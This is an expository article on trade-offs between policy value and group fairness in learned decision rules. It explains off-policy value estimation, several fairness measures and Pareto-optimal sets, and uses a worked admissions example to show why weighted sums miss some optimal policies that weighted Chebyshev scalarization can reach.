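# Trade-offs between value and fairness in learned decision policies: Pareto-optimal sets and Chebyshev scalarization

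## The problem: policy value, unfairness and a small worked example

A decision policy is a rule that turns what an organisation knows about a person or a situation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Examples include a bank's lending rule and an employment office's rule for sending job-seekers to courses. Policy learning chooses such rules from data, usually by searching for the one with the highest expected reward. A rule with a high average reward can still treat groups of people very differently. In a simple example from *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025), women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses, so the rule that maximises expected employment sends every woman to vocational training and every man to a computer course, which a public agency may well refuse to do.

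Such an agency must consider two numbers, the value of a policy (its expected reward) and its unfairness (how unequally it treats groups). Usually no single policy is best on both. The sensible candidates are the policies for which neither number can improve unless the other gets worse. They form the Pareto-optimal set, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Researchers in optimisation were studying how to find such sets long before people became interested in fair algorithms.

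### Value

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses S for a person's sensitive attribute, which defines their group, X for their other recorded characteristics, A for the action and R for the reward. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s, x) of taking action a for a person with attribute s and characteristics x. Its value V(π) is the expected reward when actions follow π. The learner looks for the policy with the highest value in a policy class Π, the set of policies it may choose from.

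Take a training programme with 100 applicants, 50 in each of two groups, who have sat an entrance test.

| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 |
| Group B | 15 | 35 |

Admitting a high scorer gains 10, admitting a low scorer loses 4, and rejecting anyone gains nothing. A policy that admits only the 55 high scorers therefore gains 55 × 10 = 550, or 5.5 per applicant. Totals are easier to read than averages, so V here is the total over all 100 applicants.

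In practice the learner is not given the figures 10 and −4. It has past records, in which some other rule, possibly a discriminatory one, decided who got in. Each record shows what happened under the action that person received, but not what would have happened under the other one. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) starts from this difficulty.

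Suppose last year's applicants had exactly the make-up in the table, and the admissions officers used their own judgement. They took 30 of the 40 high scorers and 5 of the 10 low scorers in group A, and 5 of the 15 high scorers and 5 of the 35 low scorers in group B. Those 45 trainees earned 310 in total, about 6.9 each. Admitting all 100 applicants would have earned 370, but multiplying last year's average, 310/45, by 100 gives about 689. This estimate is too high because the officers mostly picked high scorers, so their trainees earned more on average than the full group of applicants would have.

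The standard repair has two steps. First fit a regression model r̂(s, x, a) that predicts the reward from a person's group, characteristics and action. Then go through every person in the records, including those the old rule rejected, predict the reward under each action, weight the predictions by the probabilities the new policy would use, and average:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ r̂(Sᵢ, Xᵢ, a) π(a | Sᵢ, Xᵢ)

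Here the fitted model returns 10 for an admitted high scorer, −4 for an admitted low scorer and 0 for anyone rejected. Under "admit everyone", the 55 high scorers contribute 550 and the 45 low scorers subtract 180, for a total of 370.

Another method uses no reward model and instead weights each observed reward by the inverse of the probability that the old rule took that action. Last year's officers admitted one in seven of the low scorers in group B, so each of the five they admitted counts as seven. The four cells then add up to 400 − 40 + 150 − 140, which is again 370. A doubly robust score combines the two methods. It takes the reward model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the model's error on the action taken. The score stays accurate in large samples if either the reward model or the weights are right.

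All of this rests on three assumptions that Frauen and colleagues set out. First, the recorded reward must be the one that the recorded action produces. Second, the old rule must have given everyone some chance of each action. If the officers had never admitted a low scorer from group B, the records would contain no evidence about admitting such people, and any figure for that cell would be extrapolation. Third, the old rule must have acted only on recorded characteristics. If the officers admitted a few low scorers because they seemed unusually motivated, but did not record motivation, the records would overstate how well the rejected low scorers would have done. No one can tell from the records alone whether this happened.

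Even with sound assumptions, the learner picks the policy that looks best in a finite sample, and that policy may fall short of the truly best one. This shortfall, called regret, grows with the flexibility of the policy class, which is one reason to restrict the class to, say, linear cut-off rules or shallow decision trees. Econometricians commonly measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of people that rules in the class can divide into admitted and rejected in every possible way. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, showed that learning with doubly robust scores keeps regret to the order of √(VC(Π)/n), so a class with four times the VC dimension needs about four times as much data for the same guarantee. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, points out that the benchmark in results of this type is the best rule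 inside the class. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the loss from missing a better rule outside it.

### Unfairness

Unfairness U measures a gap between groups and is never negative. For the training programme, let U be the difference between the two groups' admission rates. The policy "Admit high scorers only" admits 40 of 50 people in group A and 15 of 50 in group B, so U = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

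That policy does not use anyone's group. The gap arises because the score contains information about group membership. For this reason, Frauen and colleagues warn against deleting the sensitive attribute from the data and declaring the result fair.

The admission gap is a measure of action fairness, which concerns who receives the action. Frauen and colleagues ask, as the admission gap does, that the action be statistically independent of the group, a condition also known as demographic parity. Bian and colleagues work mainly with a different version, in which people with the same characteristics must have the same chance of the action whatever their group. They measure departures from it by the average squared difference between π(1 | group A, x) and π(1 | group B, x), taken over all applicants. (They also treat counterfactual fairness, which asks whether the decision would have been the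 same had the person belonged to the other group.)

The two measures of unfairness can rank the same policies in opposite orders. "Admit high scorers only" treats equal scores equally, so its unfairness on the second measure is 0. A policy that admits the high scorers of group A and everyone in group B has admission rates of 0.8 and 1.0, a gap of only 0.2, which makes it the fairer of the two by admission gap. But it admits or rejects all 45 low scorers according to their group, so its unfairness on the second measure is 0.45. If the goal were equal treatment of equal scores, there would be no trade-off, because "admit high scorers only" would have both the highest value and zero unfairness.

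Bian and colleagues concede that conditioning on recorded characteristics can miss historical bias, because the test score may itself be a product of unequal schooling. Bearth and colleagues favour independence between action and group, but describe a case where it makes no sense, since assigning native speakers to courses in the local language would only delay them in finding work. The choice of measure has to come from the problem, and it affects much of the later analysis in any application.

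Outcome fairness concerns the results of actions. Bian and colleagues describe a government training programme that admits both groups equally, but poor transport, caring duties or money troubles keep some trainees from finishing, and one group ends up with fewer jobs. In real data on an entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates, they found one demographic group nearly 20% less likely than another to secure an internship. Outcomes are harder to control than actions because the decision-maker sets only the action. Whether a policy with exactly equal outcomes exists depends on how each group responds to the actions.

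The two kinds of fairness can conflict. In the small example, closing the gap in admissions widens the gap in results. Suppose the figures 10 and −4 are what trainees themselves gain or lose. Under "admit everyone", the admission gap is zero, but members of group A gain 7.2 on average and members of group B gain 0.2, a difference of 7.0. Under "admit high scorers only", the averages are 8.0 and 3.0, a difference of 5.0.

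Frauen and colleagues define two fairness criteria based on outcomes. One caps the difference between the groups' average outcomes at a chosen level. The other, max-min fairness, maximises the average outcome of the worse-off group. In the example, max-min fairness selects "admit high scorers only", because no policy can achieve more than 3.0 for group B. This policy also has the highest value. They proved that when the class contains every possible policy, some max-min policy also maximises total value. A learner that can treat the groups separately does the best it can for each, so the max-min criterion cannot further improve the worse-off group's average outcome.

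The outcome used to measure fairness can differ from the one that determines the decision-maker's reward. Bian and colleagues define the two separately, so an insurer's reward can be its revenue while fairness concerns its customers' welfare. From here on, U in the training example means the gap in admission rates.

### Dominance and the Pareto-optimal set

When each policy has two scores, one for value and one for unfairness, some pairs of policies cannot be ranked by their scores. Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, gives an example with pairs of numbers to be minimized: (1, 1) is better than (3, 3), but the numbers alone don't determine whether (1, 3) is better than (3, 1). She traces the usual answer, Pareto optimality, to Francis Edgeworth in 1881 and to Pareto, who developed it in 1896. Tjalling Koopmans was among the first to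 apply it, in 1951.

One policy dominates another if its value V is at least as high and its unfairness U is at least as low, with at least one of the two strictly better. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy in the class dominates it. The Pareto set contains all Pareto-optimal policies, and the Pareto front is the set of (V, U) pairs they attain.

If we leave out rules that admit some people by lottery, a rule for the training programme admits either everyone or no one in each of the four cells. That makes 2⁴ = 16 rules, few enough to check by hand. Each entry below gives V and then U. The rows show whom the rule admits from group A, and the columns show whom it admits from group B.

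| From A ↓ / From B → | Nobody | High scorers | Low scorers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0, 0 | 150, 0.3 | −140, 0.7 | 10, 1.0 |
| **Low scorers** | −40, 0.2 | 110, 0.1 | −180, 0.5 | −30, 0.8 |
| **High scorers** | 400, 0.8 | **550, 0.5 (P)** | 260, 0.1 | **410, 0.2 (Q)** |
| **Everyone** | 360, 1.0 | 510, 0.7 | 220, 0.3 | **370, 0 (R)** |

Exactly three rules are Pareto optimal:

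- P admits high scorers only (V 550, U 0.5).
- Q admits the high scorers of group A and all of group B (V 410, U 0.2).
- R admits everyone (V 370, U 0).

R has zero unfairness, so it dominates the eleven other rules worth 370 or less, including "admit nobody". Of the four remaining rules, P dominates the ones worth 510 and 400, since both are worth less than P and have wider gaps than P. That leaves P, Q and R, and none of them is dominated. No other rule is worth as much as P. Only P and the rule worth 510 are worth more than Q, and both have wider gaps than Q. Only "admit nobody" matches R's unfairness of zero, and it is worth nothing.

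Moving from R to Q raises value by 40 and unfairness by 0.2, and moving from Q to P raises them by a further 140 and 0.3. The definitions don't determine whether either step is worth taking. Miettinen notes that all Pareto-optimal solutions are equally good mathematically, and that choosing one requires a decision-maker's preference.

The Pareto-optimal set also depends on the policy class. If the law forbids the programme to use an applicant's group, Q is unavailable and only four rules remain: admit nobody, the high scorers, the low scorers or everyone. Of these, P and R are Pareto optimal.

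"Admit nobody" is a hopeless rule, but it is weakly Pareto optimal. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025), a paper on evolutionary search with several objectives, defines a solution as weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative is strictly better on every objective. "Admit nobody" meets this condition because no rule has unfairness below zero, so none can be strictly better on both objectives. Every Pareto-optimal policy also meets it, as can some policies that nobody would want. The four weakly Pareto-optimal rules here are P, Q, R and "admit nobody". Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, observe that weakly Pareto-optimal solutions are sometimes easier to compute than Pareto-optimal ones. However, a programme that used a computer only to find the smallest possible admission gap could get "admit nobody" as readily as "admit everyone".

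The ideal point combines the best attainable value of each objective taken separately, here V = 550 (from P) and U = 0 (from R). No single rule reaches it, and one that did would dominate all the others. A utopian point is strictly better than the ideal point on every objective, for instance V = 560 and U = −0.1. The gap U cannot be negative, but this doesn't matter because the utopian point is used only as a reference for measuring distances.

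### From sixteen rules to real ones

The same sorting works on policies estimated from real records. Bearth and colleagues compared eleven rules for assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to programmes such as computer or vocational courses. They measured value as months in work during the 31 months after a programme began. They measured disparity as the association between programme and group (gender combined with Swiss or foreign nationality), on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for complete dependence.

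| Rule | Months in work | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best predicted programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| The same, with predictions adjusted for fairness | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Everyone on a computer course | 17.87 | 0 |

Only the last three of the eleven rules are undominated on these two columns. The caseworkers' choices are worse on both measures than the fairness-adjusted rule, and even than sending everyone on the same course. Policy value varies by only 0.3 of a month across the whole front, so choosing a fairer rule on it lowers value only slightly in this case.

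The other seven rules were decision trees shallow enough for a person to read, or variants of them, and the fairness-adjusted predictions beat all seven on both value and disparity. If readability counts as a third objective, three of the trees become Pareto optimal again and the Pareto set grows from three rules to six. Some of the trees differ by only a few thousandths of a month, which is probably too small to detect with these estimates.

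Value and fairness do not always conflict. In the entrepreneurship data on 335 students, Bian and colleagues found that the value-maximising policy admitted everyone and was also perfectly fair in its actions. A trade-off appeared only after they capped admissions at 179, the number the programme had actually admitted.

Listing every rule quickly becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, together with the group, make 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells, and the number of all-or-nothing rules over them has 617 digits. A class of linear cut-off rules is infinite, because its weights and thresholds vary continuously. The task is to compute the Pareto-optimal set, or a good approximation to it, when the policy class is too large to list.

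## 1951–1968: weighted sums and the optimal policies they miss

The oldest way to search a large policy class is to put a price on unfairness. Choose a number m, the amount of value worth giving up to reduce the gap between groups by one unit, and look for the policy that minimises

550 − V + m × U

The loss, 550 − V, is how far a policy falls short of the best attainable value, so both terms are now to be kept small. Any ordinary optimisation method can minimise a single number, and repeating the search for many values of m ought to trace out the Pareto set. This weighted sum is the simplest scalarization (a way of turning several objectives into one). Many methods for training fair classifiers use it. As Wei and Niethammer (2021) observe in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, they minimise prediction error plus a multiple of unfairness.

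The Princeton mathematicians Kuhn and Tucker worked out much of the theory in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951). In one of their problems, a producer of several goods wants more of each. They showed that a Pareto-optimal production plan maximises the total worth of the output at some set of positive prices if two conditions hold. The plan must be what they called proper, and outputs must be concave functions of the activities, meaning that averaging two plans yields at least the average of their outputs.

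In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), Negishi proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of consumers' utilities, and used this to show that an equilibrium exists. His proof starts from any set of weights, finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum, and derives the corresponding prices. It then raises a consumer's weight if their share would cost less than their income at those prices, and lowers it if their share would cost more. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights needs no adjustment. With those weights, each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, so the largest weights go to people who gain little utility from an extra dollar, typically the rich. The weights that a Pareto-optimal outcome corresponds to therefore need not reflect anyone's view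 of what is fair.

Arthur Geoffrion, a RAND Corporation consultant, gave the theory a cleaner form in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (1967), a memorandum for the US Air Force that he published as a journal article in 1968. He proved results in both directions, from weights to Pareto-optimal solutions and back.

### From weights to Pareto-optimal policies

Any policy π* that minimises loss plus m × U over the class, with m above zero, is Pareto optimal. A policy that dominated π* would have no more loss and no more unfairness than π*, and strictly less of at least one. Since both terms have positive weights, its sum would be lower than that of π*, which is impossible because π* has the lowest sum in the class.

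The same argument works for any number of objectives if every weight is positive. It doesn't depend on the shape of the policy class, so it applies to sixteen rules, decision trees or neural networks, as long as the search finds the global minimum. Wei and Niethammer say only that the weighted sum gives weakly Pareto-optimal solutions, but positive weights guarantee Pareto optimality.

The argument fails when a weight is zero, so a programme that minimises the gap alone can end up admitting nobody. A minimiser is then sure to be Pareto optimal only if it is unique, because any policy that dominated it would also be a minimiser.

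Geoffrion also proved that if π* minimises the sum, then any policy that lowers the loss by an amount d must raise U by at least d/m, and any policy that lowers U by d must raise the loss by at least m × d. He called a Pareto-optimal solution properly efficient if there is a fixed number M such that every alternative that improves one objective worsens some other objective by at least 1/M of that improvement. For a minimiser of a weighted sum of k objectives, his proof gives M as k − 1 times the largest ratio between two of the weights.

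### A rule that no price selects

In the training programme, the three Pareto-optimal rules have these losses and gaps: P (high scorers only) has 0 and 0.5, Q (the high scorers of group A and all of group B) has 140 and 0.2, and R (everyone) has 180 and 0. Their weighted sums at several prices are:

| m | P | Q | R | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 160 | 180 | P |
| 200 | 100 | 180 | 180 | P |
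| 300 | 150 | 200 | 180 | P |
| 360 | 180 | 212 | 180 | P and R tie |
| 500 | 250 | 240 | 180 | R |

For Q to beat P, 140 + 0.2m must be less than 0.5m, which requires m above 467. For Q to beat R, 140 + 0.2m must be less than 180, which requires m below 200. No value of m satisfies both conditions, so Q is never chosen. As m rises, the choice switches directly from P to R at m = 360.

Moving from P to Q lowers value by 140 and the gap by 0.3, a loss of 467 per unit of gap. Moving from Q to R lowers value by 40 and the gap by 0.2, a loss of only 200 per unit. Any weight on the gap large enough to favor Q over P therefore also favors R over Q, so a weighted sum never selects Q.

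A programme might still need Q. If a court ordered it to keep the gap at 0.2 or less, Q would be the best of the sixteen rules. An analyst who had only the results of a weighted-sum search would pick R and lose another 40.

### From Pareto-optimal policies back to weights

Whether every Pareto-optimal policy minimises some weighted sum depends on the shape of the attainable set, in which each policy is a point with its loss on the horizontal axis and its unfairness on the vertical axis. Better policies lie further down and to the left. Adding every point above or to the right of an attained point extends the set but leaves the Pareto front unchanged, because attained points dominate all the added ones.

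Now take a Pareto-optimal policy with loss L* and unfairness U*.

1. No point of the extended set has both a lower loss than L* and a lower unfairness than U*, since otherwise some policy would be strictly better on both. The point (L*, U*) therefore lies on the boundary of the set.
2. Suppose the extended set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The supporting hyperplane theorem then provides a line through (L*, U*) that has the entire set on one side. (A hyperplane, in the definition that Border (2016) gives in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, is the set of points x with p · x = α for some nonzero vector p, and in two dimensions it is a line.) In numbers, there are weights w₁ and w₂, not both zero, such that w₁L + w₂U ≥ w₁L* + w₂U* for every point (L, U) in the set. This is the only step that needs convexity.
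3. The extended set contains points arbitrarily far to the right of (L*, U*). If w₁ were negative, the weighted sum would fall without limit along them, which contradicts the inequality. So w₁ is at least zero, and the same argument upwards shows that w₂ is too.

The policy therefore minimises a weighted sum with non-negative weights. The proof assumes only that no other policy is strictly better on both objectives, so it also covers weakly Pareto-optimal policies. *Supportedness in Multiobjective optimization* (2025) calls the solutions of weighted sums "supported points" and notes that they are the same as the weakly Pareto-optimal points whenever the extended set is convex.

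Step 2 fails for the sixteen rules because the extended set isn't convex. The point halfway between P and R has a loss of 90 and a gap of 0.25, but no rule has a loss of at most 90 and a gap of at most 0.25. Q has a gap of 0.2 and a loss of 140, while the straight line from P to R has a loss of 108 at that gap, so every downward-sloping line through Q has P or R below it.

Convexity also depends on the scale used to measure unfairness. If the programme penalised the square of the gap, P, Q and R would have unfairness 0.25, 0.04 and 0. Squaring keeps the order of the gaps, so the same rules stay Pareto optimal, but now Q has the lowest sum for every m between 667 and 1,000. At m = 800, for example, the sums are 200 for P, 172 for Q and 180 for R. Two analysts who agree on which rules are fairer can therefore get different sets of policies from the same method if one of them squares the gap.

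### Admission by lottery

A policy can also give people a chance of admission. Let a_H and a_L be the probabilities of admission for high and low scorers in group A, and b_H and b_L those in group B. Then

V = 400a_H − 40a_L + 150b_H − 140b_L

U = |0.8a_H + 0.2a_L − 0.3b_H − 0.7b_L|

Value is linear in the probabilities. The expression inside the bars, group A's admission rate minus group B's, is also linear, so its absolute value, U, is convex. Averaging the probabilities of two policies therefore gives exactly the average of their values and at most the average of their gaps. The averaged policy is at least as good as the midpoint between the two on the plot, so the midpoint belongs to the extended set. The same holds for every other point on the segment, so the extended set is convex.

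The lottery does more than fill in the dent. P has a gap of 0.5 in favour of group A. Admitting one low scorer from group B closes the gap by 0.02 and lowers V by 4, a loss of 200 per unit of gap. Rejecting a high scorer from group A closes it by the same amount but lowers V by 10. Admitting 25 of the 35 low scorers from group B therefore closes the gap completely with the smallest loss of V. Then 40 of the 50 applicants in each group get in, U is zero, and V is 550 − 100 = 450.

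No policy can do better than this exchange rate. U is at least as large as the signed difference inside the bars, so V − 200U is at most V minus 200 times that difference. Working this out gives

V − 200U ≤ 240a_H − 80a_L + 210b_H ≤ 450

So every policy, with or without a lottery, satisfies V ≤ 450 + 200U. Policies that admit all high scorers, no low scorers from group A and between 0 and 25 low scorers from group B reach this bound. The Pareto front is the line V = 450 + 200U, for U from 0 to 0.5.

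Of the three rules, only P is still Pareto optimal. The lottery for 25 places has the same zero gap as R but a value of 450 instead of 370. Admitting 15 of group B's low scorers gives the same gap as Q, 0.2, but a value of 490 instead of 410.

Mixing P and Q can beat every point on the line from P to R because P favours group A by 0.5, Q favours group B by 0.2, and these opposite gaps cancel. Following P with probability 2/7 and Q with probability 5/7 gives a gap of zero and a value of 450, the same as the lottery for 25 places. In practice, if the programme chooses at random between P and Q once for the whole year, one group does worse whichever policy is chosen, whereas drawing 25 names from the 35 gives equal admission rates every time. A separate draw for each applicant, with a 5/7 chance of success, falls between the two. The number admitted would typically differ from 25 by two or three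 people, or about 0.05 in group B's admission rate.

Some organisations will not want to hold lotteries. Wei and Niethammer note that a completely random classifier is perfectly fair by almost every measure, but that people would dislike its arbitrariness. Drawing 25 names from 35 people with the same score is arbitrary to a lesser degree, and the ten not drawn may still find it unfair.

If the law bans using an applicant's group, the front changes but stays convex. The programme can then choose only one admission probability for high scorers and one for low scorers. The best policies admit all high scorers and the same share of low scorers in both groups, which gives the straight front V = 370 + 360U from R to P. R is Pareto optimal again, and value falls by 360 per unit reduction in the gap instead of 200.

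Convexity requires a policy class that contains the mixtures of its members. Averaging two linear cut-off rules usually produces a rule that admits some people by lot, which is not a cut-off rule. The same problem arises with shallow decision trees. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, rely on convexity to choose which coal-fired power plants should get equipment that removes sulphur dioxide. Following Negishi, they describe the Pareto-optimal policies for two groups of communities as the minimisers of a weighted sum of the groups' health outcomes, and prove this with a separating line. They derive convexity from the linearity of each group's outcome in the policy. This is valid when treatment probabilities can vary freely, but linearity alone would not be enough for a class of yes-or-no rules. Policies that make a series of decisions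 over time need a separate argument for convexity.

### Ties on a straight front

With lotteries allowed, the theorem guarantees that every Pareto-optimal policy minimises some weighted sum, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find them all. Along the front, loss is 100 − 200U, so the weighted sum is

100 + (m − 200)U

If m is below 200, the minimum is at U = 0.5, which is P. If m is above 200, the minimum is at U = 0, the lottery for 25 places. At m = 200 the sum equals 100 everywhere on the front, so all its policies tie. A search that tries m = 100, 150, 250 and 300 finds only these two policies, although the front has infinitely many. A search that tries m = 200 returns whichever tied policy the software reaches first.

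Estimation error makes this worse, because a small difference in the data can move the decision from one end of the front to the other. The switch comes when m is 50 times the loss on a low scorer, and the programme has to estimate that loss from its records. If the estimate is 4.1 instead of 4, the switch comes at 205, and a programme using m = 200 gets P, with a gap of 0.5. If the estimate is 3.9, the switch comes at 195, and the same programme gets a gap of zero.

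The front normally has straight stretches when applicants fall into a finite number of cells and unfairness is a difference in rates, because the problem is then linear apart from the absolute value. With more cells, the front would usually have more corners. A weighted sum would return those corners, but it would still return the points between them only as ties. The programme could get a gap of 0.2 by maximising value subject to that limit, which gives a value of 490. Weighted Chebyshev scalarization, which penalises the largest weighted shortfall instead of the total, can also reach points inside a straight stretch, and it can reach Q among the sixteen rules.

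### Exact fairness at no finite price

Squaring the gap gets rid of the ties. This isn't an artificial choice, since the action-fairness measure that Bian and colleagues use is an average of squared differences. The weighted sum along the front becomes

100 − 200U + mU²

For m above 200 it has a single minimum, at U = 100/m. Setting m to 500 gives a gap of 0.2 and setting it to 1,000 gives 0.1, so the search can now reach the middle of the front. It can't reach the end, because no finite m brings the gap to zero. Even m = 10,000 leaves a gap of 0.01, with a value of 452. The lottery for 25 places is still Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum with positive weights selects it.

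Kuhn and Tucker had met the same problem. In their example, a plan x ≥ 0 produces x of one good and 2x − x² of a second. The plan x = 1 is Pareto optimal because it yields the most of the second good. But with prices v₁ and v₂, the best plan is x = 1 + v₁/(2v₂), which is above 1 whenever both prices are positive. Raising x slightly, from 1 to 1 + h, gains h of the first good and loses only h² of the second. They thought it natural to accept such a trade, so they excluded x = 1 as not proper.

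Their definition uses only the rates of change at the point itself, and Geoffrion found a case that it fails to exclude. If the objectives are x² and −x³, both to be maximised, then neither changes to first order at x = 0, so the point passes Kuhn and Tucker's test. Yet a small positive x gains x² and loses only x³, and the ratio of gain to loss, 1/x, grows without limit as x approaches 0. Geoffrion's definition also excludes this point, because it requires that ratio to stay within a fixed bound M. He proved that if the feasible set is convex and the objectives are concave, the properly efficient solutions are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum of the objectives with strictly positive weights.

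The proof that a properly efficient point maximises a sum with positive weights applies the separation argument once for each objective. If x⁰ is properly efficient with bound M, then no feasible x improves objective i and also improves the combination fᵢ + Mfⱼ for every other objective j. By separation, x⁰ therefore maximises a sum with non-negative weights in which fᵢ has weight 1. Then x⁰ also maximises the total of these sums over all i, in which every objective has a weight of at least 1.

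Under the squared gap, the lottery for 25 places is improper. Allowing a small gap u raises value by 200u and worsens fairness by u², so the ratio of gain to loss is 200/u, which grows without limit as u shrinks. Under the plain gap the ratio is always 200, so the same lottery is proper. Geoffrion argued that improper solutions are undesirable for a decision-maker who always wants more of the objective. Someone who squares the gap for computational convenience may not accept that conclusion, since the law or a public promise may require equal rates. For them, the small remaining gap is a side effect of the squaring.

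The lottery is at least the limit of what the weighted sum returns as 100/m shrinks towards zero. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved more generally in 1953 that every Pareto-optimal point of a closed convex set is a limit of points that positive weights select. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) show in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that the converse can fail with three or more objectives, because a sequence of such points can converge to one that another point dominates. This can't happen with two objectives, such as value and unfairness.

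Che and colleagues also give an exact method for convex sets, which optimises weighted sums in successive rounds. Each round considers only the solutions left from the round before, and there are never more rounds than objectives. Weights may be zero in the early rounds but must all be positive in the last. A point is Pareto optimal if and only if some such sequence of weights selects it. For the training programme with a squared gap, two rounds are enough. The first puts all the weight on fairness and keeps every policy with a gap of zero, including "admit nobody" (value 0), "admit everyone" (value 370) and the lottery for 25 places (value 450). The second puts positive weight on both objectives and selects the lottery, because it has the highest value of these equally fair policies.

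## 1976–1983: the theorems on weighted Chebyshev scalarization

Weighted sums miss rule Q because adding the two objectives lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on the other. Weighted Chebyshev scalarization instead measures how far a policy falls short on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the policy by the largest product. The best policy has the lowest score.

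Chebyshev scalarization is named after Pafnuty Chebyshev (often spelled Tchebycheff), a nineteenth-century Russian mathematician who studied approximations that minimize the largest error. According to *Analysis of the weighted Tchebycheff weight set decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization* (Helfrich, Perini and colleagues, 2023), Geoffrion applied the idea to problems with two objectives in 1967. V. J. Bowman (1976) was among those who proposed it for finding Pareto-optimal solutions more generally, including when the objectives are nonlinear. Ralph Steuer and Eng-Ung Choo published the central theorems in 1983, along with a practical procedure for using them.

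Let f₁, …, f_k be the objectives, all to be minimised. Here they are the loss L = 550 − V and the gap U. Pick a reference point z = (z₁, …, z_k) that no policy beats on any objective, and a positive weight wᵢ for each objective. The score of a policy π is

S(π) = maxᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ(π) − zᵢ)

For the training programme, let z be a loss of −20 and a gap of −0.1. Neither number can be negative, so z is a utopian point. The distances from it are:

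| Rule | Loss + 20 | Gap + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P (high scorers only) | 20 | 0.6 |
| Q (A's high scorers, all of B) | 160 | 0.3 |
| R (everyone) | 200 | 0.1 |
| Admit nobody | 570 | 0.1 |

With weights of 1/160 for the loss and 1/0.3 for the gap, P's weighted distances are 0.125 and 2, so P scores 2. Q's are 1 and 1, so Q scores 1. R's are 1.25 and 0.33, so R scores 1.25. Q has the lowest score.

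### How a corner fits into a dent

On the plot with loss on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, the points with a score of at most t are those with

L ≤ −20 + t/w₁ and U ≤ −0.1 + t/w₂

This region extends left and down from a right-angled corner at its top right. As t grows, the corner moves away from z along a ray. Dutta and Kaya (2011), in *A New Scalarization and Numerical Method for Constructing Weak Pareto Front*, give the ray's direction as (1/w₁, …, 1/w_k), so a heavier weight on an objective makes the corner move more slowly along that axis. Minimising the score means moving the corner outwards until the region first touches an attainable point.

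With the weights above, the corner reaches Q at t = 1, where the loss is 140 and the gap is 0.2. P is outside the region because its gap of 0.5 is too high, and R is outside because its loss of 180 is too high.

Minimizing a weighted sum moves a slanted line up and to the right until it first touches an attainable point. A policy can therefore minimize the sum only if no attainable point lies below the line through it. Every such line through Q has P or R below it, so no weighted sum selects Q. The right-angled region requires only that no attainable point lie both below and to the left of Q, which is nearly the definition of Pareto optimality.

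Dutta and Kaya note a standard way to minimise the maximum, which is to introduce one extra variable γ and minimise it subject to wᵢ(fᵢ(π) − zᵢ) ≤ γ for every i. If lotteries are allowed, the loss is linear in the admission probabilities and the absolute value in U splits into two linear constraints, so the problem is a linear programme. If only all-or-nothing rules are allowed, it becomes an integer programme. The maximum has a kink wherever two weighted distances are equal, which complicates training by gradients. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also analyses a smoothed version.

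### What a minimiser is guaranteed to be

**Every minimiser of the score is weakly Pareto optimal.** Suppose π* minimises S and some policy π′ were strictly better on every objective. Then for each i,

wᵢ(fᵢ(π′) − zᵢ) < wᵢ(fᵢ(π*) − zᵢ) ≤ S(π*)

Every weighted distance of π′ would be below S(π*), so the largest, S(π′), would be too. That contradicts the choice of π*.

The word "weakly" is needed here. With weights of 0.0001 on the loss and 10 on the gap, R's weighted distances are 0.02 and 1, and those of "admit nobody" are 0.057 and 1. Both score 1, the lowest of all sixteen rules. The weight on the loss is so small that a difference of 370 in value doesn't affect the score, so a solver can correctly return either rule.

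**If all minimisers have the same objective values, they are Pareto optimal.** Suppose some π′ dominated the minimiser π*. Then fᵢ(π′) ≤ fᵢ(π*) for every i, so S(π′) ≤ S(π*) and π′ is also a minimiser. But π′ differs from π* on at least one objective, which contradicts the assumption. (Two policies with identical losses and gaps are no problem, since neither dominates the other.)

In practice it is hard to tell whether a minimiser is unique in this sense, because an optimiser usually returns only one policy. The lexicographic Chebyshev method deals with this by solving a second problem. It first finds the lowest possible score, and then, among all policies with that score, picks one with the smallest sum f₁ + … + f_k. Gardiner and Steuer (1994), in *Unified interactive multiple objective programming*, describe the second step as choosing the tied point with the smallest sum of distances to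 z along the axes, which is equivalent because z is fixed.

**Every policy that the lexicographic method returns is Pareto optimal.** Suppose the method returns π* and some π′ dominates it. As before, S(π′) ≤ S(π*), so π′ passes the first step. The sum of its objectives is strictly smaller than that of π*, because no term is larger and at least one is smaller. So the second step would not have returned π*, a contradiction.

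In the tie above, R has a sum of 180 and "admit nobody" has a sum of 550, so the second step picks R. Bian and colleagues chose this version for their fair policies.

The second step adds two quantities in different units, a loss in the hundreds and a gap below 1, which can matter when two Pareto-optimal policies tie. With the weights 1/160 and 1/0.6, P and Q both score 1. The sums are 0.5 for P and 140.2 for Q, so the method returns P. If the programme recorded its loss in thousands and rescaled z and the weights to match, the scores would not change, but the sums would be 0.5 for P and 0.34 for Q, and the method would return Q. Both policies are Pareto optimal, so the theorem holds either way, but near such a tie the choice of units can determine which policy the method returns.

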